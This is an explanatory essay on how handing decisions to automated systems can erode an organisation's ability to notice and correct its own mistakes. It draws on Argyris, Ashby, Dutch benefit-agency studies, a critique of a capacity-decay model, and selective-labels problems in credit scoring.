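# How dependence on automated systems can weaken an organisation's ability to see and correct its own behaviour

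## How an organisation notices and corrects its own mistakes

Self-correction is an organisation's ability to notice its own mistakes, find their causes, change what it does and check that the change worked. Benefit agencies, hospitals and banks all depend on it, because none of them gets every decision right the first time. They learn of mistakes from staff who know the work, from people who complain or appeal, and from records and outside audits. Any such route is a feedback channel if the information reaches someone who can change the decisions.

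Since the 1960s, organisations have handed a growing share of their routine decisions to automated decision systems, meaning software that makes a decision or recommends one that people usually follow. The software is normally faster than the staff it replaces and often more consistent. But those staff also noticed some of the organisation's own faults, so an organisation that replaces them might lose part of its ability to correct itself while its results still look good. The evidence is uneven, both on whether this happens and on whether automation is to blame when it does.

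### The four steps

Argyris (1982) wrote in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* that an organisation learns to the extent that it identifies and corrects errors, and that it must also be able to tell when it is failing to do so. An error here is a mismatch between the intended and actual results of an action. Robinson, in *Single and Double Loop Learning*, credits this definition to Argyris and his co-author Donald Schön.

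The process of correcting a mistake can be split into four steps, each of which depends on something different. Noticing the mistake requires information about what a decision did. Explaining it requires knowledge of the work, much of it tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the job and nobody has written it down. Changing the behaviour requires authority. Verifying the change requires a later check, ideally by someone who remembers what the change was supposed to fix.

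Authority alone may not be enough for the third step. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of how institutions keep control of the AI they adopt, describes two hypothetical hospitals that cannot change course. In one, an oversight committee can order a system suspended, but the hospital cannot safely run the service without it. In the other, switching systems would be technically easy, but nobody has a duty to consider a well-founded complaint.

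The closest thing to a measurement of the whole sequence is a survey of Dutch workplace safety professionals. In *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013) divided learning into investigating, planning, intervening and evaluating, and asked respondents how well their organisations did each. Of the 303 respondents analysed, 65% thought their organisation investigated well, 60% that it planned well, 51% that it intervened well and 38% that it evaluated well. Respondents most often named evaluation as the main bottleneck (20%), followed by incident reporting (19%). Organisations that did evaluate often checked only whether someone had carried out the remedy, not whether it had worked.

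Drupsteen and colleagues multiply the four percentages and conclude that organisations use less than 10% of their potential to learn. That figure is probably too low, because multiplying treats the steps as independent, and the survey's statistics suggest that respondents who rated one step highly tended to rate the others highly too. The share who would credit their organisation with all four could be as high as 38%. Still, the last step is weak, for reasons unrelated to decision software.

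### A benefits office before and after automation

A hypothetical benefits office pays a monthly housing supplement to people on low incomes. Under one of its rules, any money from an employer counts as income in the month it arrives.

In March a caseworker opens the file of a hospital porter whose income has tripled, which under the rule stops his supplement. The figure looks odd to her because porters do not earn that much, so she asks the colleague at the next desk. He remembers that the hospital has just settled a pay dispute and owed its staff two years of arrears. She phones the porter, who confirms this and sends a payslip. She uses her discretion to restore his supplement, then writes to the policy unit that the rule penalises people whose employers pay late. The unit amends the rule so that arrears count in the months the claimant earned them. In June she sees that two more such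 files have been decided correctly.

Suppose the office had automated before anyone spotted the fault. The system receives payroll data from the tax authority, calculates the entitlement and sends a letter. Six of the sixty caseworkers remain to review exceptions, which are claims that the system could not complete or flagged as a risk. The porter's claim is not an exception, because his data are complete and the software has applied the rule as written. An officer can correct his case if he appeals, but otherwise nobody looks at it.

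| Feedback channel | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker reads the file | Every claim | Exceptions only | Disappears for routine claims |
| Asking a colleague | Sixty people who handle ordinary claims | Six people who handle unusual ones | Narrows |
| Claimant's reply before the decision | Phone call or interview | Pre-filled form to check online | Narrows |
| Staff report of a faulty rule | Anyone who applies the rule | Exceptions team and help desk | Narrows |
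| Complaint or appeal | One route among several | Main route by which a person sees a routine claim | Survives, with more depending on it |
| Audit and courts | Available | Available | Survives |
| Later check on a changed rule | Caseworkers see the next claims | Happens only if someone schedules it | Disappears unless the office replaces it |
| Statistics on all decisions | Slow and patchy | Fast and complete | Widens |

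The last row matters because an analyst with every decision in one database could find all the claimants whose income jumped for a single month, which no caseworker could have done. However, the analyst would first have to think of searching for that pattern.

The exceptions team has a blind spot that Argyris described in offices run by people. Managers cannot follow everything, so they set standards and step in only when results fall outside them, a practice called management by exception. Their information has to be abstract to be manageable, and it shows them errors that are already exceptional. People close to the work have richer information and can correct errors earlier. Argyris was writing about managers and their subordinates. Applying his point to software is a small inference, because the porter's claim is wrong without being exceptional. Even on the claims they see, the six officers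 may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it or to miss a problem that the system did not flag.

Much the same has happened in real offices. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Dutch student grant system was automated. Officials once knew most of their applicants and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were getting on. By the early 1980s they did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected. The agency that collected traffic fines went further and at first left its telephone number off the penalty notice.

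Some channels for correcting mistakes still worked at the student-grants agency. Around 1996, large numbers of student complaints and employees' dislike of what had become conveyor-belt work helped bring about a reorganisation. An administrative court also rejected the way the designers had translated the travel-expenses rules into software. The reorganisation led to a system that needed even fewer people to handle forms, so management responded to the complaints with more automation. Bovens and Zouridis did not measure how many wrong decisions the agency made at any stage, so it is unclear whether students were better or worse off.

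A later study of Dutch child benefit describes a case even closer to the invented office. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in 2014 the computer made 77% of the decisions on new applications, and officials made the rest, mainly on possible frauds and claims with an international element. Much of the data came from other agencies, and in most situations the receiving agency did not check its content. It expected citizens to report errors, through a procedure that did not always work well. Correction could also fail at the third step. In the child-benefit and income-tax systems studied, staff sometimes could not delete a retracted decision that the system had stored as a code, and could only attach a note that it was wrong.

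### Correcting a case, a rule or a goal

In March the caseworker corrected the porter's case and, separately, got the rule corrected. She could have gone further and questioned the design of the benefit by asking whether a monthly income test suits people with irregular pay at all.

Argyris and Schön's best-known distinction, between single-loop and double-loop learning, separates the second of these from the third. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects errors without changing its objectives or policies. Argyris compares this to a thermostat that turns the heat on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Double-loop learning begins when someone asks whether 68 is the right setting. By that standard, the amended arrears rule is still single-loop, because the office always wanted to pay people on low incomes and has only got better at it. Some writers, however, apply "double-loop"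 to any repair that goes beyond the individual case.

Organisations often correct a single case without going on to correct the rule behind it. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) draws on 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses in nine American hospitals, most of them chosen for their reputation for nursing excellence. When supplies or information were missing, the nurses did only what was needed to continue the patient's care in 93% of cases. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another ward and was pleased with her solution. Nurses drew attention to the underlying problem in only 7% of cases, and that figure includes passing mentions to the right person.

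Double-loop learning meets more resistance, and better information systems do not necessarily help. Argyris advised the top managers of a large newspaper who were constantly trying to defeat one another and who believed that a clearer structure and tighter financial information would ease the conflict. A year after they got both, some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones remained and were now hidden by the new financial system.

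Organisations that deploy AI may also make shallow repairs. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) argues on conceptual grounds that they record the lesson of an incident as one more prohibition or "guardrail" without asking whether the decision was based on an adequate set of factors. In the benefits office, this would mean a special exemption for hospital porters, followed by another for bus drivers.

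### Fixed rules, trained models and language-model agents

How hard an error is to explain depends partly on the software that made it. A fixed-rule system applies conditions that people wrote down, so in principle a programmer can find the line that mishandles arrears, but this can be harder in practice. Zouridis and colleagues examined two Dutch systems that had grown by additions over many years, and even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the administrative process.

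Developers train a machine-learning system on past cases and their outcomes, and the training procedure fits a statistical pattern that links the two. The system therefore has no single line of code containing a faulty rule that someone could find and correct. If someone discovers that the model refuses too many people with irregular pay, the remedy is usually different data or a new round of training, and either may change other decisions as well.

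A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a series of tasks with limited supervision. It might read the porter's letter, request the payslip and draft a decision. This could let the organisation learn more from claimants than the fixed-rule system allowed, since they could explain themselves in their own words. But the agent may be harder to audit. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026), which discusses screening for a national research-funding programme, contrasts a traceable method, which helps an agency audit and refine its criteria, with a language-model method whose behaviour depends on the wording of its instructions. The second is harder to audit systematically, even when it gives a justification for each result.

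Trained models also become less accurate without anyone changing them. This is called model drift, and it happens when the world increasingly differs from the past data used to build the model. Suppose the office trained its model when most claimants had one employer, but many now earn their living from several delivery apps. The model makes more errors than before, even though it hasn't changed. Fixed rules also become outdated, but the people who wrote them can reread them and see which assumption no longer holds.

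To detect drift, the office has to compare its decisions with the ground truth, meaning the correct answer as far as anyone can establish it. A date of birth is easy to establish, but finding out whether two people live together as a couple may take an investigation and still end in dispute. The old caseworkers established some ground truth in the course of their work, whenever they phoned someone like the porter. After automation, the office has to pay for this separately, for instance by having officers investigate a random sample of closed claims each month. Without such checks, it can report how many decisions it made and how few people appealed, but not what share of the decisions was right.

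### The causal claim and its rivals

The claim to test is that handing decisions to an automated system makes an organisation worse at one or more of the four steps than it would have been if people had kept deciding. A benefit scandal in an automated office is not enough to establish this, because at least three other explanations could fit the same facts.

An organisation may have been bad at learning of its mistakes before it automated anything. Argyris thought that lower-level staff who expect unfair treatment protect themselves by withholding or doctoring bad news, and the nurses Tucker and Edmondson studied mostly kept quiet about problems, though software was not the cause. Even when staff do report problems, little may change. In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, 52 healthcare professionals described shortcomings in how their organisations process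 incident reports, most commonly that reports rarely lead to concrete change. Staff interviewed for *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* described "lots and lots of data" that their services struggled to turn into improvement. *Analysis of incident reports in information systems for patient safety management*, which covers incidents with serious outcomes and deaths, found no improvement action in most of the analyses. To separate these existing failures from the effects of automation, a researcher needs to know how many faults staff reported before automation and how many of those reports changed a rule. If both figures were already low and stayed the same afterwards, automation did not cause the problem.

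The effects of cost-cutting are harder to separate from those of automation. An office that goes from sixty caseworkers to six will hear about fewer of its mistakes whatever software it installs. It helps to compare such an office with offices that automated but kept their staff, and with offices that cut staff without automating. If only the offices that cut staff got worse, the cuts are the likelier cause. But automation often makes the cuts possible, in which case the two explanations partly overlap. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because if the staff cuts are to blame, an office could keep the software and rehire some of the people.

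The lost knowledge may no longer have been needed. Skill erosion, the loss of ability in a task that people no longer carry out or never learned, is harmless if nobody will have to do the task again. Some of the old officials' supposed knowledge was prejudice. Officials in the Dutch student-grants office gave women less than men on the ground that women could sew their own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. To judge whether the lost knowledge is still needed, an organisation can check whether errors it would have caught still occur, and how long they last. Several years without problems are only weak evidence that it is not needed, because the need may arise only when the law changes or the system fails.

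Counting corrections will not distinguish between these explanations, since an office that changes fewer rules after automation may just have fewer bad ones. Changes of course do not always reflect learning either. Tran points out that an organisation may cancel a system because of a budget cut or a price shock, so a researcher has to trace how a particular piece of evidence reached someone with authority and affected the response. For the benefits office, that means taking a known fault, such as the arrears rule, and recording the date of each stage from the first wrong letter to the check that the repair worked. An auditor could also plant test claims with a known error and count the days until somebody reports it.

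## Theories of what an organisation loses when a system decides

The oldest argument for expecting the automated benefits office to miss things comes from cybernetics, the study of how machines, animals and organisations regulate themselves through feedback. The argument is about counting and would hold however clever the software was.

### More kinds of case than responses

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety is the number of different states something can be in. Under this law, a regulator, such as a thermostat or an office, can hold results steady only if it has at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that need different responses.

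Ashby presented this as a game. One player chooses a disturbance, the regulator sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the result of each pairing. Suppose that the benefits office receives a hundred kinds of claim (the disturbances) and its software can issue ten kinds of decision (the responses). Suppose also, as in Ashby's basic version, that no decision gives the same result for two kinds of claim. Each decision is then right for at most one kind of claim, so the software can get at most ten of the hundred kinds right. In Ashby's general form, the number of different results cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, which here is 100 ÷ 10 = 10.

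In practice, many kinds of claim call for the same treatment. If the hundred kinds need only ten treatments, ten decisions are enough. But the software must still tell apart the kinds that need different treatment, and Ashby showed that the information a regulator receives limits how well it can regulate. If a payroll feed reports only an amount and a date, the software cannot distinguish a porter's arrears from a porter's promotion. Adding an eleventh decision for arrears would not help until the feed also included the reason for the payment.

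The office's results could still look good. If the ten kinds of claim that the software handles correctly make up 97% of all claims, the office is right 97% of the time even though it gets the other ninety kinds wrong every time. An exceptions team restores some of the missing variety, since people can devise a response that no designer listed, but only for claims that reach them.

Sixty caseworkers can respond in more ways than a program with ten outputs, but some of those ways are bad, as with the Dutch officials who gave women smaller student grants. Caseworkers also never matched the full variety of claimants' lives, because they had their own forms, time limits and habits. Ashby's law is a reason to look for particular blind spots in the automated office, but it does not show whether the old office had fewer.

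### Accountability sinks

An office that lacks the right response for some claims can develop one if someone tells it about the failures. Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, describes in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) how organisations cut themselves off from such reports. In what he calls an accountability sink, nobody who hears a complaint can change the decision. A passenger who loses a seat on an overbooked flight can complain to the attendant at the gate, but the attendant has no power over the overbooking policy, and the people who wrote it never hear the complaint.

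In the automated benefits office, the porter would ring a help desk whose staff can read his letter back to him but cannot alter the calculation. An appeals officer could restore his payment, so his own case has no accountability sink. The arrears rule may well have one, however, and the next porter would get the same letter even if he won his appeal. The appeals officer has power over single cases only, the contractor who maintains the software never speaks to a claimant, and the policy unit receives monthly totals.

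An auditor looking for a sink therefore has to examine one kind of error at a time. For each kind, the auditor can list the people who hear about the error and the people who could fix its cause, then check whether anyone is on both lists or passes messages between the two groups.

This can happen without software, since a printed manual that clerks may not depart from has the same effect. Managers sometimes have decent reasons for wanting such a manual, because a policy that nobody at the counter can bend protects claimants from favouritism. Automation, however, can create a sink by accident. The caseworker's job connected the porter's story to the people who could change the rule, and once that job is gone, the connection is lost unless somebody designs a new one.

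### What the caseworker did besides deciding

Theories of organisational learning, the process by which experience changes an organisation's shared knowledge and routines, suggest what an organisation may lose besides the job itself when a system replaces a person. In a model that Richard Daft and Karl Weick published in 1984, an organisation scans its surroundings for data, interprets the data, and learns by acting on the interpretation. Daft and Weick had human interpreters in mind. *Organizations as Digital Enactment Systems* (Constantiou, Joshi and Stelmaszak, 2023) starts from their model and examines what happens to the organisation when digital technologies replace people in these activities. "Enactment" is Weick's term for the way an organisation partly creates the surroundings to which it then responds.

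Both ideas apply to the benefits office. The caseworker was scanning when she read the porter's file, and interpreting when she realised that porters do not earn that much. In the automated office, a designer did the interpreting years earlier by deciding which payroll fields count as income, so nobody is there to notice an odd figure when the data arrive.

Enactment, in which an organisation helps create the environment it then observes, can begin with the claim form. Suppose claimants must tick "employed" or "self-employed". Someone with three delivery apps and a cleaning job ticks whichever seems closer. The office's statistics then show only employees and self-employed people, which appears to confirm that the form was well designed.

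Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) argue in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* that organisations learn richly because people develop diverse patterns of action as they engage with their surroundings. If machine learning replaces those people, in their view, the organisation may end up with fewer distinct routines and may know less about the ones it has, including why and when they work. The theory concerns systems that fully replace human decision-makers, not systems that advise them, and one of the three, writing in Syracuse University's *AI and Machine Learning* (2024), describes models that make decisions without human intervention.

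Sixty caseworkers are likely to handle irregular pay in slightly different ways. One might average the last three months, while another asks for payslips. If averaging leads to fewer appeals, the others can adopt it. If one model decides every case, the office has only one way of handling irregular pay and nothing to compare it with.

The loss of causal knowledge matters when circumstances change. A model might learn that the office tends to overpay claimants who receive wages on a Friday, without anybody knowing why. If a large employer then moves its payday to Thursday, nobody can say whether the pattern should still hold.

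Balasubramanian and colleagues expect these losses to worsen the "myopia of learning", a phrase Daniel Levinthal and James March coined in 1993 for organisations' tendency to neglect the long run, distant parts of their surroundings, and failures. Balasubramanian and colleagues allow that circumstances can weaken or strengthen the effect.

One such circumstance is deliberate experiment. The office could apply two versions of a rule to randomly chosen claims and compare the results, which would teach it more than sixty private habits whose effects nobody recorded. The caseworkers' variety also had a drawback, since two claimants with identical lives could receive different amounts. So the narrowing that Balasubramanian and colleagues describe happens if nobody acts to prevent it, but the software does not make it inevitable.

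### A cycle of use and repair

Organisations forget things even without automation. Gerlach and Lange (2026), in *Fading Memories*, begin from this fact and note that traditional rule-based software helped to slow the forgetting, because it stored knowledge in a stable form. A machine-learning model is a less reliable store, because it drifts and people have to repair it. Their theory is about what repeated use and repair do to those people. University of Passau's *The AI knowledge trap*, a summary of the study from Gerlach's own university, gives quality control in a factory as an example. The cycle runs as follows:

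1. The organisation hands a task to a model. At this point the staff still know the work.
2. Staff use their expertise less. Some forget it and others leave, while newcomers gain less of it because the model does the tasks on which they would have practised.
3. Production changes and the model's predictions get worse.
4. Someone has to update the model. That means providing new training data, checking whether its variables are still relevant and judging which of its predictions were wrong. All of this takes people who know the work, and the organisation now has fewer of them.
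5. The repair is worse than it would once have been. The model goes back into use, and the staff lose more practice before the next repair.

Gerlach warns in the University of Passau summary that the decline can be gradual and unnoticed, and that employees who uncritically absorb an outdated model's predictions can corrupt their own knowledge as well. Suppose the benefits office retrains its model on 500 claims that its officers have labelled by hand. If those officers learned the job from the old model's suggestions, they will label delivery riders' claims much as it did. The new model and the officers will then agree, and a manager who takes agreement for accuracy will conclude that the system is working well.

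How much damage the cycle does depends on where the correct answers come from. In the benefits office, staff judge what is correct, so losing skilled staff directly spoils the training data. A factory gets some of its correct answers from customers who return faulty parts under warranty, although records of outcomes can also have gaps. The theory also assumes that repair remains human work. Software that could establish the correct answers itself would interrupt the cycle at the fourth step, though someone would still need to know enough to check it. An organisation can also intervene at the second step by having some staff keep doing the task, and Gerlach and Lange themselves stress deliberate human engagement alongside automation.

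The contrast with fixed rules is probably overstated. The Dutch systems whose rules even IT experts could not disentangle were poor stores of knowledge. Researchers have also described an accounting firm that lost expertise because its software did the work, even though the software had not drifted.

The University of Passau says that the study is conceptual and contains no new data. Hannover Messe's *Leveraging AI, Preserving Human Expertise* (2026), an article from an industrial trade fair, cites other research as support. In a Microsoft Research study of more than 300 knowledge workers, those who trusted generative AI more tended to report less critical thinking. In a study by Hamsa Bastani and co-authors, learners who had used an AI tool without safeguards did worse after losing access to it than learners who had never had it. Both findings are about individuals, and they make the second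 step more believable. Neither study followed an organisation through the repair of a model, so the claim that each repair leaves the organisation less prepared for the next remains untested.

### Simulated organisations

Few researchers could follow a real organisation through several cycles of this kind, but a simulation can run hundreds in an afternoon. *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (Sturm, 2023) reports a series of agent-based simulations that Sturm, Gerlach and other colleagues first published in 2021. In an agent-based simulation, a programmer gives many simulated individuals simple rules of behaviour and observes the combined result.

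Simulations of organisational learning go back to a model that James March published in 1991. March represented reality as a list of statements, each true or false. Each simulated employee believes a statement, disbelieves it or has no opinion. The organisation has its own official beliefs about the list. Employees gradually adopt these, while the official beliefs move towards those of employees who are right more often than the official beliefs are. Knowledge is the share of beliefs that match reality. March found that when everyone adopted the official beliefs quickly, the organisation ended up knowing less, because the differences between people disappeared before it could learn from them.

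In Sturm's simulated organisations, people and machine-learning systems both learn about reality and add to what the organisation knows. People can also adjust the systems.

When an organisation uses machine learning, its people can have less need to search for new ideas, because the systems can supply unorthodox ones. This suggests that software does not always narrow an organisation's range. Human adjustments to the systems mostly help, but under some conditions they help less or do harm. In turbulent surroundings, an organisation that relies on knowledge from machine learning can learn better, but only if it invests heavily in setting the systems up and coordinates them well with its people.

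The last result seems to contradict Gerlach and Lange's theory, in which a changing world exposes the model's weakness, but the two can be reconciled. Simulated employees forget only if the programmer includes forgetting, so a simulation in which people remain able to adjust the systems leaves out the loss that drives the cycle. Together, the two pieces of work suggest that machine learning helps in a changing world as long as the organisation keeps people who can set it up and correct it. An office that buys a cheap system to dismiss fifty-four of its sixty caseworkers has probably met neither condition.

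Sturm also studied a real case in which human traders worked alongside a system that learned to trade by trial and error. Together, they outperformed both the people alone and the system alone, apparently because each learned from the other. This is only one case, and trading may suit this kind of learning unusually well because every trade soon makes a profit or a loss, whereas a benefits officer who wrongly stops a payment may never find out.

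### How fast does the capacity disappear?

None of these theories comes with a speed. A recent model that does is Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. It concerns governments that hand decisions to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Sahoo defines an institution's capacity, C, as its ability to contest and modify the AI's recommendations, and has it change each year like this:

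C next year = C this year × (1 − δD − α)

D is the share of decisions that people have delegated, from 0 to 1. δ is the annual rate of loss from delegation, and α is a further annual loss only in years when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 8% and α at 9%. If an institution delegates everything and never uses its capacity, it loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year and has about 6% left after fifteen years. Sahoo places the point of no return at fifteen to twenty years.

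No term in the equation can raise capacity (C), so it can only fall or stay level, whatever the rates. Sahoo tries slower and faster rates, finds that the point of no return always arrives, after between eight and fifty years, and presents this as a sign of robustness. It would be a sign of robustness if the equation allowed for retraining or new recruits. The paper also shows capacity recovering under a full set of reforms, but the equation as printed cannot produce a recovery.

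The rates are unsupported. Sahoo credits twelve works with measurements of loss, but several of them cannot provide those measurements.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which people got better at judging when to accept an AI's advice, although Sahoo cites it as finding that their ability to correct an AI's decisions fell by 10–15% a month. Online workers played a game in which they inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from a simulated AI. They gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. Over successive rounds they learned where the AI made mistakes and came closer to the best possible score. They saw the result of each choice immediately, which may be why they improved.

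Sahoo cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* (Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown, 2009) for a loss of 10–20% a month in complex cognitive skills, but that article argues against the idea that short-term memories fade through the passage of time alone. Sahoo cites Leggett's *Feeding the Beast* for a loss of 10–15% each time someone leaves a role. Leggett's conference poster for that paper argues that corporate capitalism may already be a superintelligence, and contains no data on staff succession. According to Sahoo, Argote and Miron-Spektor's *Organizational Learning* found that manufacturers lose 5–15% of their operational knowledge when they outsource, but its abstract describes a theoretical framework and does not mention factories. Sahoo also cites a 1989 book for the annual effect of privatising British prisons, although Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992.

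Sahoo also makes an arithmetical error in scaling losses of 5–20% a month to 8–12% a year. Monthly losses compound, so 5% a month comes to 46% a year and 20% a month to 93%. A few lines later, the paper contradicts its own figures by converting 10–20% a month into 60–95% a year.

A test against American budgets does not support the model. Sahoo reports that federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, but $150 billion was closer to 5% of the total in 2007. The budgets also can't show the effect of relying on AI, because no AI system was setting them.

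Sahoo concedes that the estimates are very uncertain. Institutions may well lose capacity when they delegate, and the true rate could happen to be near 8%, but nobody can learn that from this paper.

Measuring such a rate takes repeated observations of the same organisations. Darr, Argote and Epple, in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, used a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania. The cost of making a pizza fell as a store gained experience. Researchers can use such records to estimate depreciation by checking whether recent experience lowers costs more than the same amount of older experience. They might be able to do something similar in a benefits office by measuring how long staff take to diagnose a planted error.

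### Optimisation and judgement

The theories so far describe the loss of particular things, such as a response, a route for complaints or a skill. Jemielniak argues more broadly in *The Optimization Trap* that AI often makes organisations less rational even when it makes their predictions more accurate.

The argument builds on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which is that people decide with limited information and time and settle for an answer that is good enough. Jemielniak holds that a rational organisation must also be able to notice when its categories no longer fit and to ask whether its objective is worth pursuing. Optimisation does neither, because it starts from a fixed problem.

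Jemielniak names four mechanisms. The first is proxy optimisation, in which the software optimises a measurable substitute for the real goal. An American healthcare algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019 used patients' past costs as a measure of their medical needs. It underestimated how much care Black patients needed because hospitals and insurers had spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. The second is automation bias, which Jemielniak treats as institutional as well as psychological, because a score that is part of the routine becomes a default that is hard to contest. The third is decontextualisation, in which the system acts on a category and ignores the individual case, as when a welfare system demanded a fixed address from homeless people. All three contribute to the fourth, the suppression of reflexive judgement. Precise answers discourage people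 from asking whether the target is the right one, the question that begins double-loop learning.

Complaints also become harder to make. An employee can dispute a manager's reasons for denying a promotion. Jemielniak observes that when the denial is based on a score, it looks like a measurement, which people are less inclined to dispute.

When an automated decision goes wrong, blame may fall on the person nearest to it. Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs a collision. The person had formal authority to override the system but lacked the time, information or support to do so. In an accountability sink, nobody is blamed. The organisation is unlikely to examine the system in either case, because it has already found a culprit in the crumple zone, or because nobody with power over the system has heard that anything is wrong in the sink.

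Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, accepts that the four mechanisms are real but objects that Jemielniak compares AI with human judgement at its best. Przegalinska argues that actual organisations suppress awkward questions even without software, and cites Argyris and Schön's work on single-loop learning and Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster, in which NASA's routines and culture kept people from recognising before the shuttle's launch that something was going wrong. Organisations also have rigid categories and bad targets that people designed and enforce.

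Przegalinska also objects that Jemielniak generalises from notorious failures, which every technology has. In Przegalinska's view, the healthcare algorithm is a good reason to choose better proxies and audit for bias, but not to stop using algorithms to allocate care.

This is largely right, and the healthcare case supports it more than either author says. Obermeyer and colleagues noticed the gap between cost and need by comparing the algorithm's scores with records of patients' health, although Jemielniak writes that the system's efficiency prevented anyone from noticing it. If thousands of doctors had made the same mistake using their own judgement, there would have been no scores to compare.

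Przegalinska's positive case has less support. The response refers to documented cases in which algorithms made organisations more reflective, but Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, whose work it cites at that point, argue that formal systems can open decisions to challenge. This does not show that an organisation changed course as a result. An organisation could also use a system that makes decisions easy to examine while dismissing the people who would have examined them.

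Jemielniak's claim that AI cannot step back and question the problem applies better to scoring models than to language models, which can produce a critique of a task's premises if asked. It depends on the organisation whether anyone asks for that critique and whether anyone with authority reads it.

Przegalinska and Jemielniak still disagree about how often people in an unautomated organisation question what they are doing. If they do so as rarely as the nurses in the American hospitals reported underlying problems, Przegalinska is right that organisations have less of this questioning to lose to automation than Jemielniak supposes. But a single report can get a rule changed, as the caseworker's letter about arrears did, so an organisation that loses those few reports could still lose most of its chances to correct itself.

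## Why records can hide the errors of the system that produces them

Some kinds of error leave no trace in an organisation's database of decisions, however large it is, because the decisions also determine what gets recorded. An organisation that hears less from its staff therefore can't find all its mistakes by searching the database instead.

### Loans that nobody made

Suppose a lender's software receives 10,000 applications and refuses 4,000 of them, including 1,000 from people who would have repaid. None of these 1,000 errors appears in the lender's repayment data, which covers only people who received loans. If 600 of the 6,000 borrowers default, the lender sees a default rate of 10%. That rate would be the same however many of the refused applicants would have repaid.

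This gap in the data is known as selective labels. A label is a recorded outcome that a model learns from, and labels are selective when the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him.

An organisation's records can lack outcomes for most of its cases. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications to the American online lender LendingClub in 2012. LendingClub refused 337,277 of them, so nobody knows whether those applicants, 86% of the total, would have repaid. About 46% of the applications came from people with credit scores below 660, that year's minimum, and none of them got a loan. An analyst can guess how a refused applicant with a score of 670 would have done by looking at borrowers with similar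 scores, but LendingClub had no comparable borrowers for an applicant with a score of 600.

A lender that tests its model on past borrowers will tend to overrate it, because those borrowers are the applicants an earlier model rated least risky, as Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of credit algorithms for applicants as a whole.

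Most refusals may still be right. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes a lender that granted some loans without scoring the applicants. Those borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those it had scored and accepted, so its scoring did screen out bad risks.

Retraining the model on the newest repayment data can make the problem worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with an extreme example in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants belong to one group and the rest to another, and the model can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's. Once it slightly favours the small group, it approves nobody else. Those borrowers all repay, so retraining raises the small group's score further and lowers the other group's. If the model had been trained on data from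 all applicants, it would have scored the two groups equally. A more flexible model could avoid this error, but the lender could not detect it from its repayment records, which would show every loan repaid.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose that a lender keep refused applicants in the training data and assume the worst outcomes consistent with what it knows about their chances of repaying. In simulated lending, this method produced results close to those of training on complete data. It works less well when the lender knows little about the people it refuses.

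### Approving some refusals at random

A lender can measure the missing outcomes by approving a random sample of the people it would have refused. If it approves 2% of the 4,000, or 80 people, about 20 should repay. Its estimate is then that 25% of refused applicants would have repaid, with a 95% margin of error of about 9.5 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.095

So the lender learns that roughly 620 to 1,380 of its refusals were wrong. It would need four times as many loans to halve the margin of error.

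The other 60 borrowers default. If each default costs the lender $500 and each repaid loan earns $100, the lender loses $28,000 on the sample. It is therefore right to refuse the 4,000 as a group, since lending to all of them would lose money. It can avoid wrongly refusing 1,000 of them only if it finds a way to distinguish those applicants from the other 3,000. Eighty loans are probably too few for that, but a lender that repeats the exercise every month has 960 cases after a year.

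Lenders can reduce the cost by approving more people just below the cut-off and fewer far below it, as long as they record each person's chance of approval and weight the results accordingly. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, includes the cost of decisions made while learning when calculating how to decide.

Kozodoi and colleagues had data of this kind, a sample of randomly approved loans, and knew of only a few earlier papers with anything similar. They used it to test reject inference, the common practice of guessing how refused applicants would have repaid. They found that it had only modest potential to improve a lender's model. Better estimates of how the model performs on all applicants were more useful. When the lender used these estimates to decide what share of applicants to approve, the results suggested a rise in profit of about 8%.

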